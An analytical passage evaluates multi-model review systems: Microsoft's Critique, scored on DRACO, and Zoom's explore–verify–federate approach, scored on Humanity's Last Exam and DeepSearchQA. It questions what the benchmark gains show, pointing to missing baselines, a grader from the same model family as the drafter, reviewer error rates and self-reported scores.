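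Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original DRACO paper. Microsoft also reports this as a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50. The standard error of 1.90 points gives a 95% interval of about 3.3 to 10.7, so the lead is probably real. But the two products differ in their models, search tools and instructions, any of which could account for the lead.

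The more relevant baseline is Researcher without the second model. gauravanand reports that, with the same grader, Critique improved breadth and depth by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. The gains were statistically significant on all four measures and in eight of the ten fields. This is decent evidence that the second pass makes reports better by DRACO's criteria. The largest gain was in breadth and depth, as one would expect from a reviewer instructed to look for missing angles.

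Microsoft's post doesn't show that the improvement came from checking or from using Claude, because it doesn't compare Critique with a version in which GPT revises its own draft, one in which Claude writes the whole report, or one in which a single model gets the same number of tokens. The grader, GPT-5.2, is also from the same family as the model that writes the drafts, so it may miss some of the same errors.

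A score also can't show how many errors the reviewer accepted. Suppose a draft makes 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong. One reviewer corrects 4 of the wrong claims and changes nothing else. Another corrects 8 but introduces errors into 4 claims that were right. Both final reports contain 6 wrong claims and would get the same score for accuracy, but the reviewers' false accept rates are 60% and 20%. If a worse draft had 40 wrong claims and each reviewer accepted and introduced errors at the same rates as before, 24 errors would remain after the first reviewer and about 11 after the second. This difference would matter to a customer with unusually difficult questions.

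### Zoom and Humanity's Last Exam

Zoom, the video-meeting company, used models from different developers to set a record on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Huang (2025), in *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam*, calls the method "explore–verify–federate". Several models propose lines of reasoning, challenge each other's proposals and refine them. The system then reviews all of their output in a verification phase and settles on an answer. Zoom's wider system also includes the Z-scorer, which selects or refines the models' outputs.

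The announcement doesn't explain how the verification phase judges an argument, what happens when it rejects one, or how many model calls each question takes. This makes it hard to tell whether the phase is a strict gate, a debate, or something closer to picking the best of several answers.

The system scored 48.1% in early December 2025. The best earlier result was 45.8%, from Gemini 3 Pro with tools. Later that month, Huang (2025), in *Zoom AI*, reported 53.0% after replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 and keeping Gemini 3 Pro. That change added 4.9 points, about twice the system's original lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

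On DeepSearchQA, where the task is to compile complete lists of answers from the web, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro together scored 76.3%. GPT-5 alone scored 59.4% and Gemini alone scored 56.6%. This gain is much larger, but two searches will often find items that one would miss, so merging the lists could raise the score even without review. Zoom did not publish results for either benchmark with the verification phase switched off.

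The record on Humanity's Last Exam lasted about five weeks. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% on 5 February 2026, and by July the top score was 64.7%, also from a single model. The developers reported all these scores themselves and gave their models different tools. Copies of the questions have appeared online, and some developers don't mention blocking them.

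Zoom's method might raise the scores of newer models too, so being overtaken by them doesn't prove that the checking was useless. But at least on these questions, a customer in December 2025 would have done about as well by waiting a short time for the next model as by using a complicated system.

It is even less clear what the scores mean for Zoom's customers. Huang's first announcement says the result has immediate implications for the accuracy of meeting summaries and lists of action items. Unlike an exam question, a meeting summary has no single correct answer written in advance. Its worst fault may be leaving out a decision, the kind of error reviewers find hardest to catch. Zoom published no test of summaries alongside these scores, and a note under the later announcement says some of the models might still be in testing for the version customers use.
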